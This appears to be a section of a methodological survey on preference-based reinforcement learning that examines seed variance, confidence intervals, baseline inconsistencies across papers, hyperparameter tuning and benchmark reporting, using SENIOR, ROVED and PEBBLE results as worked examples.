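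### Ten runs on one drawer

Katkuri and colleagues published the result of every run. In their smallest experiment, a vision-language model ranked three images once per round of training, or 182 times per run, and the agent had to learn to open a drawer. One version fitted the reward model to whole rankings, and the other split each ranking into pairs. The success rates at the end of training, in per cent, were:

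| Version | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rankings | 0 | 65 | 15 | 85 | 80 | 49 |
| Split into pairs | 0 | 95 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 55 |

Splitting rankings into pairs looks six points better than keeping them whole. The standard error of a mean (the standard deviation of the runs divided by the square root of their number) estimates how much the mean would typically vary across repeats of the experiment with new seeds. It is 17 points for whole rankings and 23 for pairs.

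Both versions used the same five seeds, so one can also compare them seed by seed. The differences are 0, 30, 85, −85 and 0, which average 6 with a standard error of 27.5. With five runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side:

$$6 \pm 2.78 \times 27.5 \approx 6 \pm 76$$

The data are therefore compatible with splitting being anywhere from 70 points worse to 82 points better. Without seed 2, whole rankings would lead by 14 points. Narrowing the interval to ±6 points would take about 400 runs of each version.

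Comparing runs seed by seed normally removes the luck they share, but it barely helps here because the correlation between the two rows is only 0.08. Once two reward models differ, the agents behave differently and produce different images, so a shared seed no longer gives both runs the same luck.

### Why fewer labels mean more luck

With a small budget, a few uninformative early queries can decide what the reward model learns first. The agent trains on that reward, and the next queries come from its behaviour, so an early mistake can perpetuate itself. When Katkuri and colleagues collected four rankings per round instead of one, the standard error on the drawer task fell from 17 to 11 points for whole rankings and from 23 to 3 for pairs.

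Part of that fall comes from the scale itself. If every run either succeeds or fails, the spread is greatest when half of them fail, and it shrinks as the average success rate approaches 100 per cent. Experimenters who choose a budget at which methods succeed about half the time, to leave room for a difference to show, also choose the point where chance affects the results most. Ghosh and colleagues came close to this by looking for the smallest budget at which PEBBLE succeeded more than half the time.

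The effect of extra labels is hard to measure with so few runs. On a door-closing task, Katkuri and colleagues raised the number of rankings from 182 to 910, and average success over three seeds rose from 25 to 62 per cent. The three runs went from 65 to 75, from 0 to 100 and from 10 to 10, so the second seed accounts for 33 of the 37 points gained.

A mean also doesn't show whether all runs did fairly well or a few failed outright. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) introduced RUNE, the method with a bonus for exploration, in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, PEBBLE succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts on the Sweep Into task with either 5,000 or 10,000 labels, but the standard deviation over five runs was 8 points with 5,000 labels and 40 with 10,000. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give a mean of 80 and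 a standard deviation of 40.

On Door Unlock with 5,000 labels, the reported success rates are 80 ± 40 per cent for RUNE and 66 ± 42 per cent for PEBBLE. Each mean covers five runs, so a single run can contribute up to 20 points. If one more of RUNE's runs had failed completely, PEBBLE would have had the higher mean.

### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Henderson, Islam and colleagues warned about such problems in reinforcement learning generally in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018). They trained ten agents with identical settings but different random seeds, split them into two groups of five, and found that the groups' average learning curves were clearly different.

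In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean for experiments with few runs. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. With five runs, this means dropping the best and the worst. Lee and colleagues adopted it for B-Pref, and Nabail and colleagues use it for UBP2.

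In the drawer task with four queries per round, one bad run made RL-VLM-F, which gets its reward from a vision-language model, look better than the "oracle" baseline. RL-VLM-F averaged 92 per cent and the oracle 86, but the oracle's five runs were 100, 90, 95, 100 and 45. The interquartile mean is 95 for the oracle and 93 for RL-VLM-F.

However, users sometimes need to know about the bad runs. If eight of ten runs succeed every time and two never do, the mean is 80 per cent and the interquartile mean is 100 per cent. Someone who trains only one agent still faces a one-in-five chance of failure.

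The other tool is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling. A program draws ten runs at random from the original ten, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the interquartile mean of that sample and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of these means. Lee and colleagues report such intervals for ten runs per result.

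The bootstrap can't make up for having too few runs. It gives an interval from −45 to 51 for the mean of the five differences from the drawer task, narrower than the −70 to 82 above. Because it only resamples the observed results, it tends to understate the uncertainty when there are just five runs.

Readers also need to check what a ± sign stands for. The five runs with whole rankings could appear as 49 ± 17 (standard error), 49 ± 39 (standard deviation) or 49 ± 48 (95 per cent interval). Katkuri and colleagues give standard errors, Liang and colleagues standard deviations, and Muslimani and Taylor 95 per cent intervals. Nabail and colleagues print an average over all of training next to a standard error from the final evaluation only. One baseline therefore scores 95.6 per cent with an error of 0.0, which shows that its runs ended with similar scores but doesn't measure the uncertainty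 in the 95.6.

### How many runs are enough?

B-Pref set an example by using ten runs per result. The papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly use five, though Katkuri and colleagues use three in some side experiments, and Nabail and colleagues use up to 15, depending on how complex the task is.

The number needed depends on how much the runs vary. If both methods have the same standard deviation $s$ and $n$ runs each, the 95 per cent interval for the gap between their means is roughly

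$$\text{gap} \pm t \, s \sqrt{2/n}$$

where $t$ is about 2 for large $n$ and 2.3 for five runs per method. The table gives its half-width in percentage points, once for stable runs and once for runs that vary as much as those on Door Unlock:

| Runs per method | Standard deviation of 10 | Standard deviation of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±23 | ±91 |
| 5 | ±15 | ±58 |
| 10 | ±9 | ±38 |
| 15 | ±7 | ±30 |

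Five runs are enough to confirm a 20-point lead between two stable methods. If some runs succeed and others fail outright, even 15 aren't.

Some significance tests can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold with five runs. One is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results. With five pairs, its two-sided version can't give a $p$-value below 0.0625, even if one method wins all five. Nabail and colleagues use this test and report significance only where they have enough seeds.

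When a paper makes many comparisons, some differences can look significant by chance. Katkuri and colleagues compared their two ways of using a ranking at three ranking sizes on three tasks. One of the nine comparisons had a $p$-value of 0.045. If the two ways were equally good and the tests independent, at least one of the nine $p$-values would fall below 0.05 about 37 per cent of the time. Correcting for the number of tests raised that $p$-value to 0.405.

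Small leads are more convincing if they recur on many tasks. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) reports normalised success rates on Door Open of 0.65 for its own method and 0.62 for PEBBLE, a gap that means little by itself. A paired test over the paper's Meta-World tasks gives $p = 0.006$, because the method leads PEBBLE fairly consistently. Such a test can rule out luck, but not a disadvantage that affects every run, such as badly chosen settings for PEBBLE.

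### One baseline, several scores

PEBBLE is useful for judging how comparable papers are, because so many teams have run it as a baseline. If experiments in different laboratories were equivalent, its score on a given task with a given number of labels should be about the same everywhere. Three papers give these success rates on Meta-World:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE's success rate | Reported by |
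|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 250 | 82% | Ni and colleagues |
| Door Lock | 500 | 38% | Muslimani and Taylor |
| Window Open | 200 | 34% | Muslimani and Taylor |
| Window Open | 250 | 20% | Ni and colleagues |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 42% | Muslimani and Taylor |
| Door Unlock | 1,000 | 52% | Ni and colleagues |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | Liang and colleagues |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 66% | Liang and colleagues |
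| Door Open | 1,000 | 60% | Ni and colleagues |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | Liang and colleagues |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 4% | Muslimani and Taylor |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | Liang and colleagues |

The clearest conflict is on Door Lock, where PEBBLE scored 82 per cent in Ni and colleagues' paper and 38 per cent in Muslimani and Taylor's, even though Ni and colleagues used half as many labels. The 82 per cent lies outside the 95 per cent interval that Muslimani and Taylor give for their score, which runs from 8 to 68 per cent. Chance may still account for part of the gap, because Ni and colleagues' score has its own error and Door Lock is the most extreme of several comparisons. The length of training may account for more of it, since Ni and colleagues' PEBBLE agents were at 60 per cent after 500,000 steps and reached 82 per cent only after a million.

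The other tasks show less conflict. The two scores on Window Open are compatible because the interval around the 34 per cent score is ±37 points. On Door Unlock, the scores across three papers rise with the budget, as expected if the experiments were equivalent, but errors this large could hide considerable differences. The budgets on Drawer Open differ too much for a fair comparison.

Normalised scores can differ just as much. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports a normalised return of 0.87 for PEBBLE on Cheetah-run, a running task from the Control Suite, while *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* reports 0.33. This is weaker evidence than the Door Lock scores, because different budgets or ways of normalising could have produced much of the gap.

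The ranking of the baselines can also change between papers. On Window Open, Ni and colleagues report 60 per cent for RUNE, 44 for Meta-Reward-Net and 20 for PEBBLE. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* reports 43 per cent for Meta-Reward-Net, 40 for PEBBLE and 35 for RUNE. A new method that beat RUNE by ten points on this task would beat all three baselines by at least ten points in the first paper, but would beat Meta-Reward-Net by only two in the second.

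### What the name PEBBLE leaves open

PEBBLE includes an exploration phase, relabelling and an off-policy learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. The choice of base algorithm can affect scores more than the improvement a paper is testing. On Cheetah-run, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* reports 0.87 for PEBBLE and 0.71 for the re-implemented 2017 method, which uses the on-policy algorithm PPO. The paper's two additions raise PEBBLE's score to 0.90 and 0.93. PEBBLE and the 2017 method differ in more than their learning algorithms, but two papers that built the same addition on different bases would report very different scores.

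Even with SAC fixed, researchers still have to choose many numbers. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's weights. On Meta-World, Lee and colleagues use 0.0003, as do Ni and colleagues, while Ghosh and colleagues use 0.0001. All three use networks with three layers of 256 units on Meta-World, but Lee and colleagues use two layers of 1,024 for the Control Suite. The exploration phase, the segments and the feedback sessions also vary in length, as the table of experimental settings and the text around it showed.

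In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each environment. For example, their learning rate for PEBBLE is 0.0005 on the two-legged walker and 0.0001 on the four-legged robot. Ni and colleagues instead took the baselines' settings from the original papers, but settings that suited thousands of labels may not suit 250. A baseline with inherited settings can therefore score lower than it would after tuning, so part of a new method's lead over it may come from the difference in tuning.

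### The best of several settings

SENIOR and RUNE both add a bonus for exploration to the learned reward and reduce it over time. The weight of the bonus at step $t$ is

$$\beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

Ni and colleagues tried decay rates $\rho$ of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 for SENIOR's bonus and reported the best results. The bonus halves every 69 steps at 0.01 and every 6,931 steps at 0.0001, so a run of a million steps has practically no bonus at 0.01. They also list three decay rates for RUNE, but PEBBLE has no such parameter. They chose how often SENIOR updates one of its buffers separately for each task, and did the same for the size of a buffer in QPA.

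Reporting the best of several settings raises the expected score even if the setting makes no difference. Suppose an agent learns a task in 80 per cent of runs and fails completely in the rest, whichever of three decay rates it uses. With five runs per rate, the expected average for each rate is 80 per cent, but the expected best of the three averages is 94. The extra 14 points are luck, and they would disappear if the experimenters ran the chosen setting again with new seeds and reported only those runs.

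Picking the best seed has a similar effect. To test their agents on a real robot arm, Ni and colleagues adapted some simulated tasks to match the real set-up, retrained the agents and picked the best policy from all the seeds. The best PEBBLE policy opened the door in 95 per cent of simulated attempts, compared with an average of 60 per cent in the main experiment. Picking the best policy is reasonable before a hardware test, but its success rate isn't directly comparable with an average. The adapted task may also have been easier, so selection may not explain the whole difference. On the real arm, the selected PEBBLE policy opened the door in 10 of 20 attempts.

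Sometimes only the new method has a parameter worth tuning. UBP2 plans a set number of steps ahead, and Nabail and colleagues tuned that number separately for each task. Increasing it from 7 to 11 improved success on all three tasks for which they show the comparison. RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net don't plan, so they have no equivalent setting. Planning further ahead is a real advantage of the method, but choosing the best number of steps for each task requires knowing how well each version performed.

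### Tuning against the hidden reward

Researchers in these experiments withhold the task reward from the learner but use it for tuning. They train agents with several settings, measure each agent's return or success rate, and keep the best setting. This gives the final agent information about the task that doesn't count against the label budget. A real user who turned to preferences because there was no reward function would have no such score for choosing settings.

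Tuning can use many more labels than the published budget shows. For the 2017 method on Meta-World, Lee and colleagues chose the interval between feedback sessions from four values and the number of queries per session from five, which makes 20 combinations. If they tried each combination once with 10,000 labels, they would have used 200,000 labels, or about 222 hours of rating at four seconds per label, while the published budget for one run would still be 10,000.

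The simplest way to account for tuning is to count the labels it uses. If experimenters try $k$ settings on a task with $n$ labels each and report the best, a user who follows the same procedure needs $k \times n$ labels and some way to judge $k$ finished agents. For SENIOR, three decay rates with 250 labels each would take 750 labels. The fourfold efficiency gain that Ni and colleagues claim would then shrink to a factor of 1.3 against a rival that needed exactly 1,000 labels and no tuning.

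This count is too harsh if one decay rate works nearly everywhere, because a user could then adopt it without any search. Experimenters can show that it does by choosing all settings on a few practice tasks, fixing them, and reporting results only on other tasks. If a method needs tuning for each new task, the rater can watch the trained agents and pick the best without using the task reward, much as Merk and colleagues' rater chose which version of the drone's policy to keep. That adds only a few judgements, but each candidate agent still needs its own training run and, if it learns online, its own labels.

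Giving every method the same amount of tuning makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the scores more realistic. B-Pref optimised the settings of both its reference algorithms for each environment. A user without a task reward to tune against should still expect both to do somewhat worse than their published scores.

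## How can two published results be compared?

A reader can check most of the conditions behind two published scores without running any code. The early checks are quick and often settle the matter:

1. Restate each claim with its conditions. "Needs fewer labels" is incomplete without the task, the rival method, the score both must reach and the length of training.
2. Match the task, its version and the measure.
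3. Match the labels and the environment steps, counting labels from every source.
4. Match the rater.
5. Match the learning algorithm and the exploration phase.
6. Check that an agent with a trivial reward fails on the task.
7. Compare intervals as well as averages.

Two published results are *comparable as printed* if the method is the only difference that could plausibly affect the scores. They are *comparable through a shared baseline* if other conditions differ, but both teams ran the same third method and it behaved the same way in both papers. Otherwise, they are *not comparable without a rerun*.

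The second step requires checking how each task is set up, because tasks with the same name can differ. *PAWS* (2026) uses Meta-World tasks under their usual names, but the goal moves between episodes, the agent can see the goal's position, and the arm starts in random positions. On this version of Drawer Open, the offline method DPPO succeeded in 9 and 13 per cent of attempts in the paper's two settings. Choi and colleagues reported 35.9 per cent for DPPO on their Drawer Open task. The recordings also differed, so the modified task may not explain the whole gap.

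Both results also have to use the same measure, because return and success rate can rank the same agents in opposite orders. In the recordings that *PAWS* uses for Window Close, the agent's average return rose from 669 to 906 between 70,000 and 80,000 training steps, while its success rate fell from 48 to 14 per cent. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch on Door Open, where its method had the highest return but a relatively low success rate.

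### SENIOR and ROVED on the same window

SENIOR and ROVED both claim to need fewer labels, and they have three Meta-World tasks in common: Door Open, Window Open and Window Close. Window Close is the easiest to compare because ROVED's project page lists the label counts for it.

With their conditions restored, the two claims are:

- **SENIOR:** with 250 oracle labels and a million environment steps, the version built on Meta-Reward-Net succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts, the version built on PEBBLE in 98 per cent, and PEBBLE itself in 60 per cent.
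- **ROVED:** with 1,000 oracle labels, plus labels from an image-text model, it matched PEBBLE with 2,000.

The first claim compares success at the same number of labels, and the second compares how many labels are needed to reach the same success. Converting one into the other requires scores at several label budgets, which Ni and colleagues report for two other tasks but not for this one.

The remaining steps compare these settings:

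| Step | Condition | Ni and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Version of the task reward | Not named | Not named | Unknown |
| 2 | Measure | Success rate, in a table | Success rate, as curves | Yes, but only one printed number |
| 3 | Labels from the rater | 250 | 1,000 | No |
| 3 | Labels from elsewhere | None | Image-text model | No |
| 3 | Feedback sessions | 5 labels every 5,000 steps | 250 labels at the start, then up to 32 every 3,000 steps | No |
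| 3 | Segment length | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | Environment steps | 1,000,000 | Not given in the text | Unknown |
| 4 | Rater | Program using the task reward | "Oracle" | Probably |
| 5 | Learning algorithm | SAC, learning rate 0.0003 | SAC, learning rate 0.0001 | Partly |
| 5 | Exploration phase | 9,000 steps | 6,000 steps, 1,000 of them random | Nearly |
| 6 | Trivial reward | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |
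| 7 | Runs | 5 | 5 | Yes |

SENIOR and ROVED differ most in their labels. SENIOR's 250 labels last for about 250,000 steps. ROVED could use up its 1,000 labels after 78,000 steps, because 24 sessions are enough for the 750 that remain after the start.

It is also unclear how many machine-made labels ROVED had. Ghosh and colleagues give a total of 30,000 training pairs, but also write that labelling stops when either the total or the oracle budget runs out. If it stopped when the oracle budget ran out, the reward model could have had only about 3,300 pairs on this task. Checking the published code or asking the authors could settle which description is right.

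Ghosh and colleagues define the oracle, which rates the behavior, as a person or a large vision-language model. But the labels in their main experiment probably came from a program, as they did in SENIOR. They tested a vision-language model separately and on only some tasks because of its cost. A person is also unlikely to have provided the labels, because PEBBLE's five runs on the drawer task used 25,000 labels each, which would have taken about 139 hours in total at four seconds per label.

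Neither paper includes agents trained on a trivial reward, but ROVED has a partial substitute, agents trained only on the image-text model's scores. Those agents had no meaningful success, so exploration plus a poor reward wasn't enough. But a misleading reward can be worse than none, so agents trained on a constant reward would be a cleaner test.

The last step needs the spread between runs, which SENIOR's results table omits. On Window Close, PEBBLE was at 60 per cent after both 500,000 and 1,000,000 steps, and RUNE was at 80 per cent both times. Five runs that each always succeed or always fail could produce these averages. If three of PEBBLE's runs succeeded and two failed, the standard error is 24.5 points, and SENIOR's 40-point lead over PEBBLE has a 95 per cent interval of ±68 points. If all five runs were near 60 per cent, the average would be the same but the lead would be secure.

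These two results are not comparable as printed. One label budget is four times the other, one method has an extra source of labels, and only one result has a printed success rate.

### Can PEBBLE connect the two papers?

Both teams also ran PEBBLE. If it was the same in both papers, a reader can set the gaps over PEBBLE side by side:

$$A - B \approx (A - P_1) - (B - P_2)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the scores of the two new methods, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are PEBBLE's scores in their respective papers. Anything that raises all scores in one paper by the same amount, such as an easier version of the task, cancels out.

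Subtracting each paper's baseline from its method's score before comparing the methods has two weaknesses. Success rates stop at 100 per cent, so a method can lead a baseline at 60 per cent by at most 40 points, and a baseline at 90 per cent by at most 10. The result also contains the random error of four averages instead of two. If each average comes from five runs with a standard deviation of 40 points, the 95 per cent interval is about ±76 points, compared with ±58 when the two methods' scores are compared directly.

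To check whether two papers tested PEBBLE in the same way, a reader can compare its settings and then its scores. Ni and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues both tested it on Window Close, but with different learning rates and numbers of labels. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, PEBBLE already succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts with 250 labels. Ghosh and colleagues gave it 1,000 or 2,000 labels, so their results don't show how it performs with 250.

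A second shared baseline allows a stricter check, because the gap between the two baselines should also be the same in both papers. SENIOR and ROVED both include PEBBLE and Meta-Reward-Net. On Door Open, SENIOR reports 38 per cent for Meta-Reward-Net and 60 per cent for PEBBLE. ROVED reports that Meta-Reward-Net made moderate gains over PEBBLE. Unless Door Open is an exception to that general statement, the baselines rank in opposite orders in the two papers.

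The gap between two methods can also change from task to task within one paper. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, RUNE ended 40 points ahead of PEBBLE on Window Open but 4 points behind it on Door Unlock. A reader therefore has to check a shared baseline on the same task rather than rely on the gap from another task.

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the ROVED team, offers the best remaining chance of a comparison. It tested PEBBLE on Door Open with 1,000 labels, the same number as in the SENIOR experiment. But it again reports success rates only as curves, and the learning rates still differ. A reader could measure the end of PEBBLE's curve and see whether it lies near 60 per cent. Even a match would be weak evidence, because each average comes from only five runs.

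The same team can use different label budgets in different papers. In the earlier paper, Ghosh and colleagues gave their method 1,000 labels on Drawer Open and PEBBLE up to 2,000. A year later, on a task with the same name, they gave ROVED 5,000 labels and PEBBLE up to 25,000. A claim that their method needs half as many labels as PEBBLE means little if PEBBLE mostly fails at the chosen budget.

SENIOR and ROVED therefore cannot be compared without a rerun. A reasonable rerun would train both methods and PEBBLE on Window Close with 250, 500 and 1,000 labels, using ten seeds for each combination (90 runs in total) and the same task version and SAC settings throughout. It should also report ROVED's machine-made labels separately. The two methods may be compatible, since SENIOR changes which clips the rater sees and where the agent explores, while ROVED changes who labels the clips, so someone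 could try to combine them.

### What shared benchmarks fix

Such reruns would be less necessary if papers used common tasks, labels and settings. Four projects have tried to provide some of these:

| Project | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Signs of later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Pref (2021), by Lee and colleagues | Four online tasks, six simulated raters, a normalised score, reference code | Real people, camera images, sparse rewards | Many papers use its tasks, but fewer use its full set of raters |
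| Uni-RLHF (2024), by Yuan and colleagues | Human labels for 30 datasets, offline training code | Methods that choose their own queries | Other papers also train all methods on one fixed set of human labels |
| LiRE's datasets (2024), by Choi and colleagues | Offline recordings on which wrong rewards mostly fail | Online learning, large-scale human labels | A 2026 paper reuses its human labels for one task |
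| Multi-type feedback (2025), by Metz and colleagues | Six kinds of simulated feedback, one scheme for adding errors, public code | Human effort per item, realistic error levels | None among the papers discussed here |

Uni-RLHF comes closest to making published offline results directly comparable. Two teams that use its labels with the same recordings and learning algorithm remove most of the differences in the checklist. Yuan and colleagues released the labels partly because the experimental set-up and the number of annotators can change results considerably. But a fixed set covers only the pairs that somebody has already labelled, so a method such as SENIOR, whose main idea is to ask about different pairs, needs new labels.

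The newest of the four projects goes beyond comparisons. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulate six ways in which a person could guide an agent:

- a rating of a clip from 1 to 10
- a comparison of two clips
- a demonstration of good behaviour
- a correction that improves on a given clip
- a description that assigns a value to a group of similar states and actions
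- a comparison of two such groups

Their ten tasks were six with simulated bodies, three driving tasks, and Sweep Into from Meta-World. For each task, they took clips from 20 saved stages of expert agents and built five datasets, each with 10,000 clips of 50 steps or, for descriptions, 10,000 groups. To simulate errors, they perturbed the underlying reward before producing the feedback, so that the errors were similar in size across all six kinds of feedback. For comparisons, this mostly affected pairs with similar rewards.

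With error-free feedback, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best. This result is weak evidence about which kind to request from people, because a simulated description gives the reward model the average task reward of a group, a number that a person would not know. The same number of responses also takes more work for some kinds of feedback than for others, since steering a robot through 50 steps takes much longer than choosing between two clips.

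Even the notation can mislead, because a larger $\beta$ means more errors in Metz and colleagues' error formulas but fewer in B-Pref. Metz and colleagues also leave out pairs whose rewards differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation, which removes the comparisons on which B-Pref's Stoc teacher makes the most errors.

### How far have later papers adopted them?

B-Pref's tasks have been adopted more widely than its raters. ROVED's eight tasks include both of B-Pref's robot-arm tasks. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) also tests on both and adds a human study on Window Open. But papers that share a task may use different numbers of labels. For Button Press, Lee and colleagues used 10,000 or 20,000 labels, while Ghosh and colleagues gave PEBBLE 2,000 or 4,000.

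Papers have adopted the simulated raters less consistently. Driss and colleagues cite B-Pref's Equal but replace its ties with random answers. Ni and colleagues use only the oracle in their main comparison. In a side experiment on two tasks, they made 10 per cent of the answers wrong, as B-Pref's Mistake does, and performance dropped sharply for both SENIOR's selection rule and QPA. This is useful evidence about robustness, but it covers only two selection rules, not all the methods in the main table.

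Offline papers increasingly share human labels, judging by a few recent cases. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains every method on the same human labels, with the same offline algorithm and five seeds, so differences in data collection can't affect the ranking. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reuses the human labels that Choi and colleagues collected for the task of pressing a button from above, and others from the Preference Transformer paper.

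The second paper also sets a standard budget of 2,000 preference pairs, but lets some rival methods request more labels because they were designed to. This may be a fair way to run those methods, but it means even a fixed protocol doesn't guarantee equal budgets. These 2026 papers build their experiments from existing tasks and labels, and none provides a common test for both online and offline methods.

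Shared tasks also become less useful for comparison as methods improve. The stronger version of SENIOR succeeds in 90 to 100 per cent of attempts on all six of its tasks, which leaves later methods little room to do better at the same budget. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) argues that success rates discard information and so saturate benchmarks. It proposes comparing recorded attempts in pairs, which can still distinguish two agents that both succeed. This requires no new experiments if the original team kept its recordings.

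### What should a new paper report?

Most of the missing information in the SENIOR and ROVED comparison would have been cheap to print. Scores at several budgets and with several raters cost more. As an example, take a study of two online methods on four tasks, with ten runs per result. One budget and one rater require 80 training runs. The additions would cost roughly this much:

| Addition | What a reader can check with it | Extra cost |
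|---|---|---|
| Scores at three more budgets | Whether the ranking depends on the number of labels | 240 runs |
| Two imperfect raters at one budget | Whether the ranking survives wrong or missing answers | 160 runs |
| A trivial-reward agent on each task | Whether the task needs a learned reward | 40 runs |
| The score of every seed | How certain the gap is, by any statistical method | A small table |
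| The clips and their labels | How the rater behaved and whether another reward model does better | About 17 megabytes per run with 1,000 labels |
| A person's answers to 200 of the same pairs | How often a person agrees with the simulated rater | About 13 minutes of rating |

The storage estimate assumes 50-step clips, with the 39 state values and four action values per step that Ghosh and colleagues give for Meta-World. With 200 pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the agreement rate is at most about ±7 points. That is precise enough to detect a serious mismatch, but it doesn't show whether the methods would rank in the same order with human labels. Testing that on one task, with two methods, five runs per method and 250 labels per run, would require 2,500 human labels, or just under three hours of rating at four seconds per label.

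Two further items take only a few lines to report. One is the exact version of the task and its reward, which is easier to state now that McLean and colleagues have released both sets of Meta-World rewards. The other is the complete settings of each baseline, including its labeling schedule.

One objection to strict standards is that they favour large groups. In the example, the additions raise the number of runs from 80 to 520. If each run takes six hours on one graphics card, the study takes 130 days instead of 20. A small team would have to wait that long or rent more hardware, and might drop a good idea because it could do neither.

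The objection is strong against a rule that every paper must test everything on every task, but much weaker against the items that need little or no extra computation. The other items take fewer runs if a team varies the budget and the rater on a single task. Three extra budgets then take 60 runs and two extra raters take 40. With three trivial-reward runs on each of the four tasks, the total is 192 runs instead of 520. Small teams can also test an offline reward model on Yuan and colleagues' published labels without hiring raters.

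Reporting requirements could also depend on what a team claims. A team that claims its method needs fewer labels should show scores at several label budgets, and one that claims robustness should test several raters. A team that proposes a new reward model without claiming either advantage could report results for one budget and one rater.
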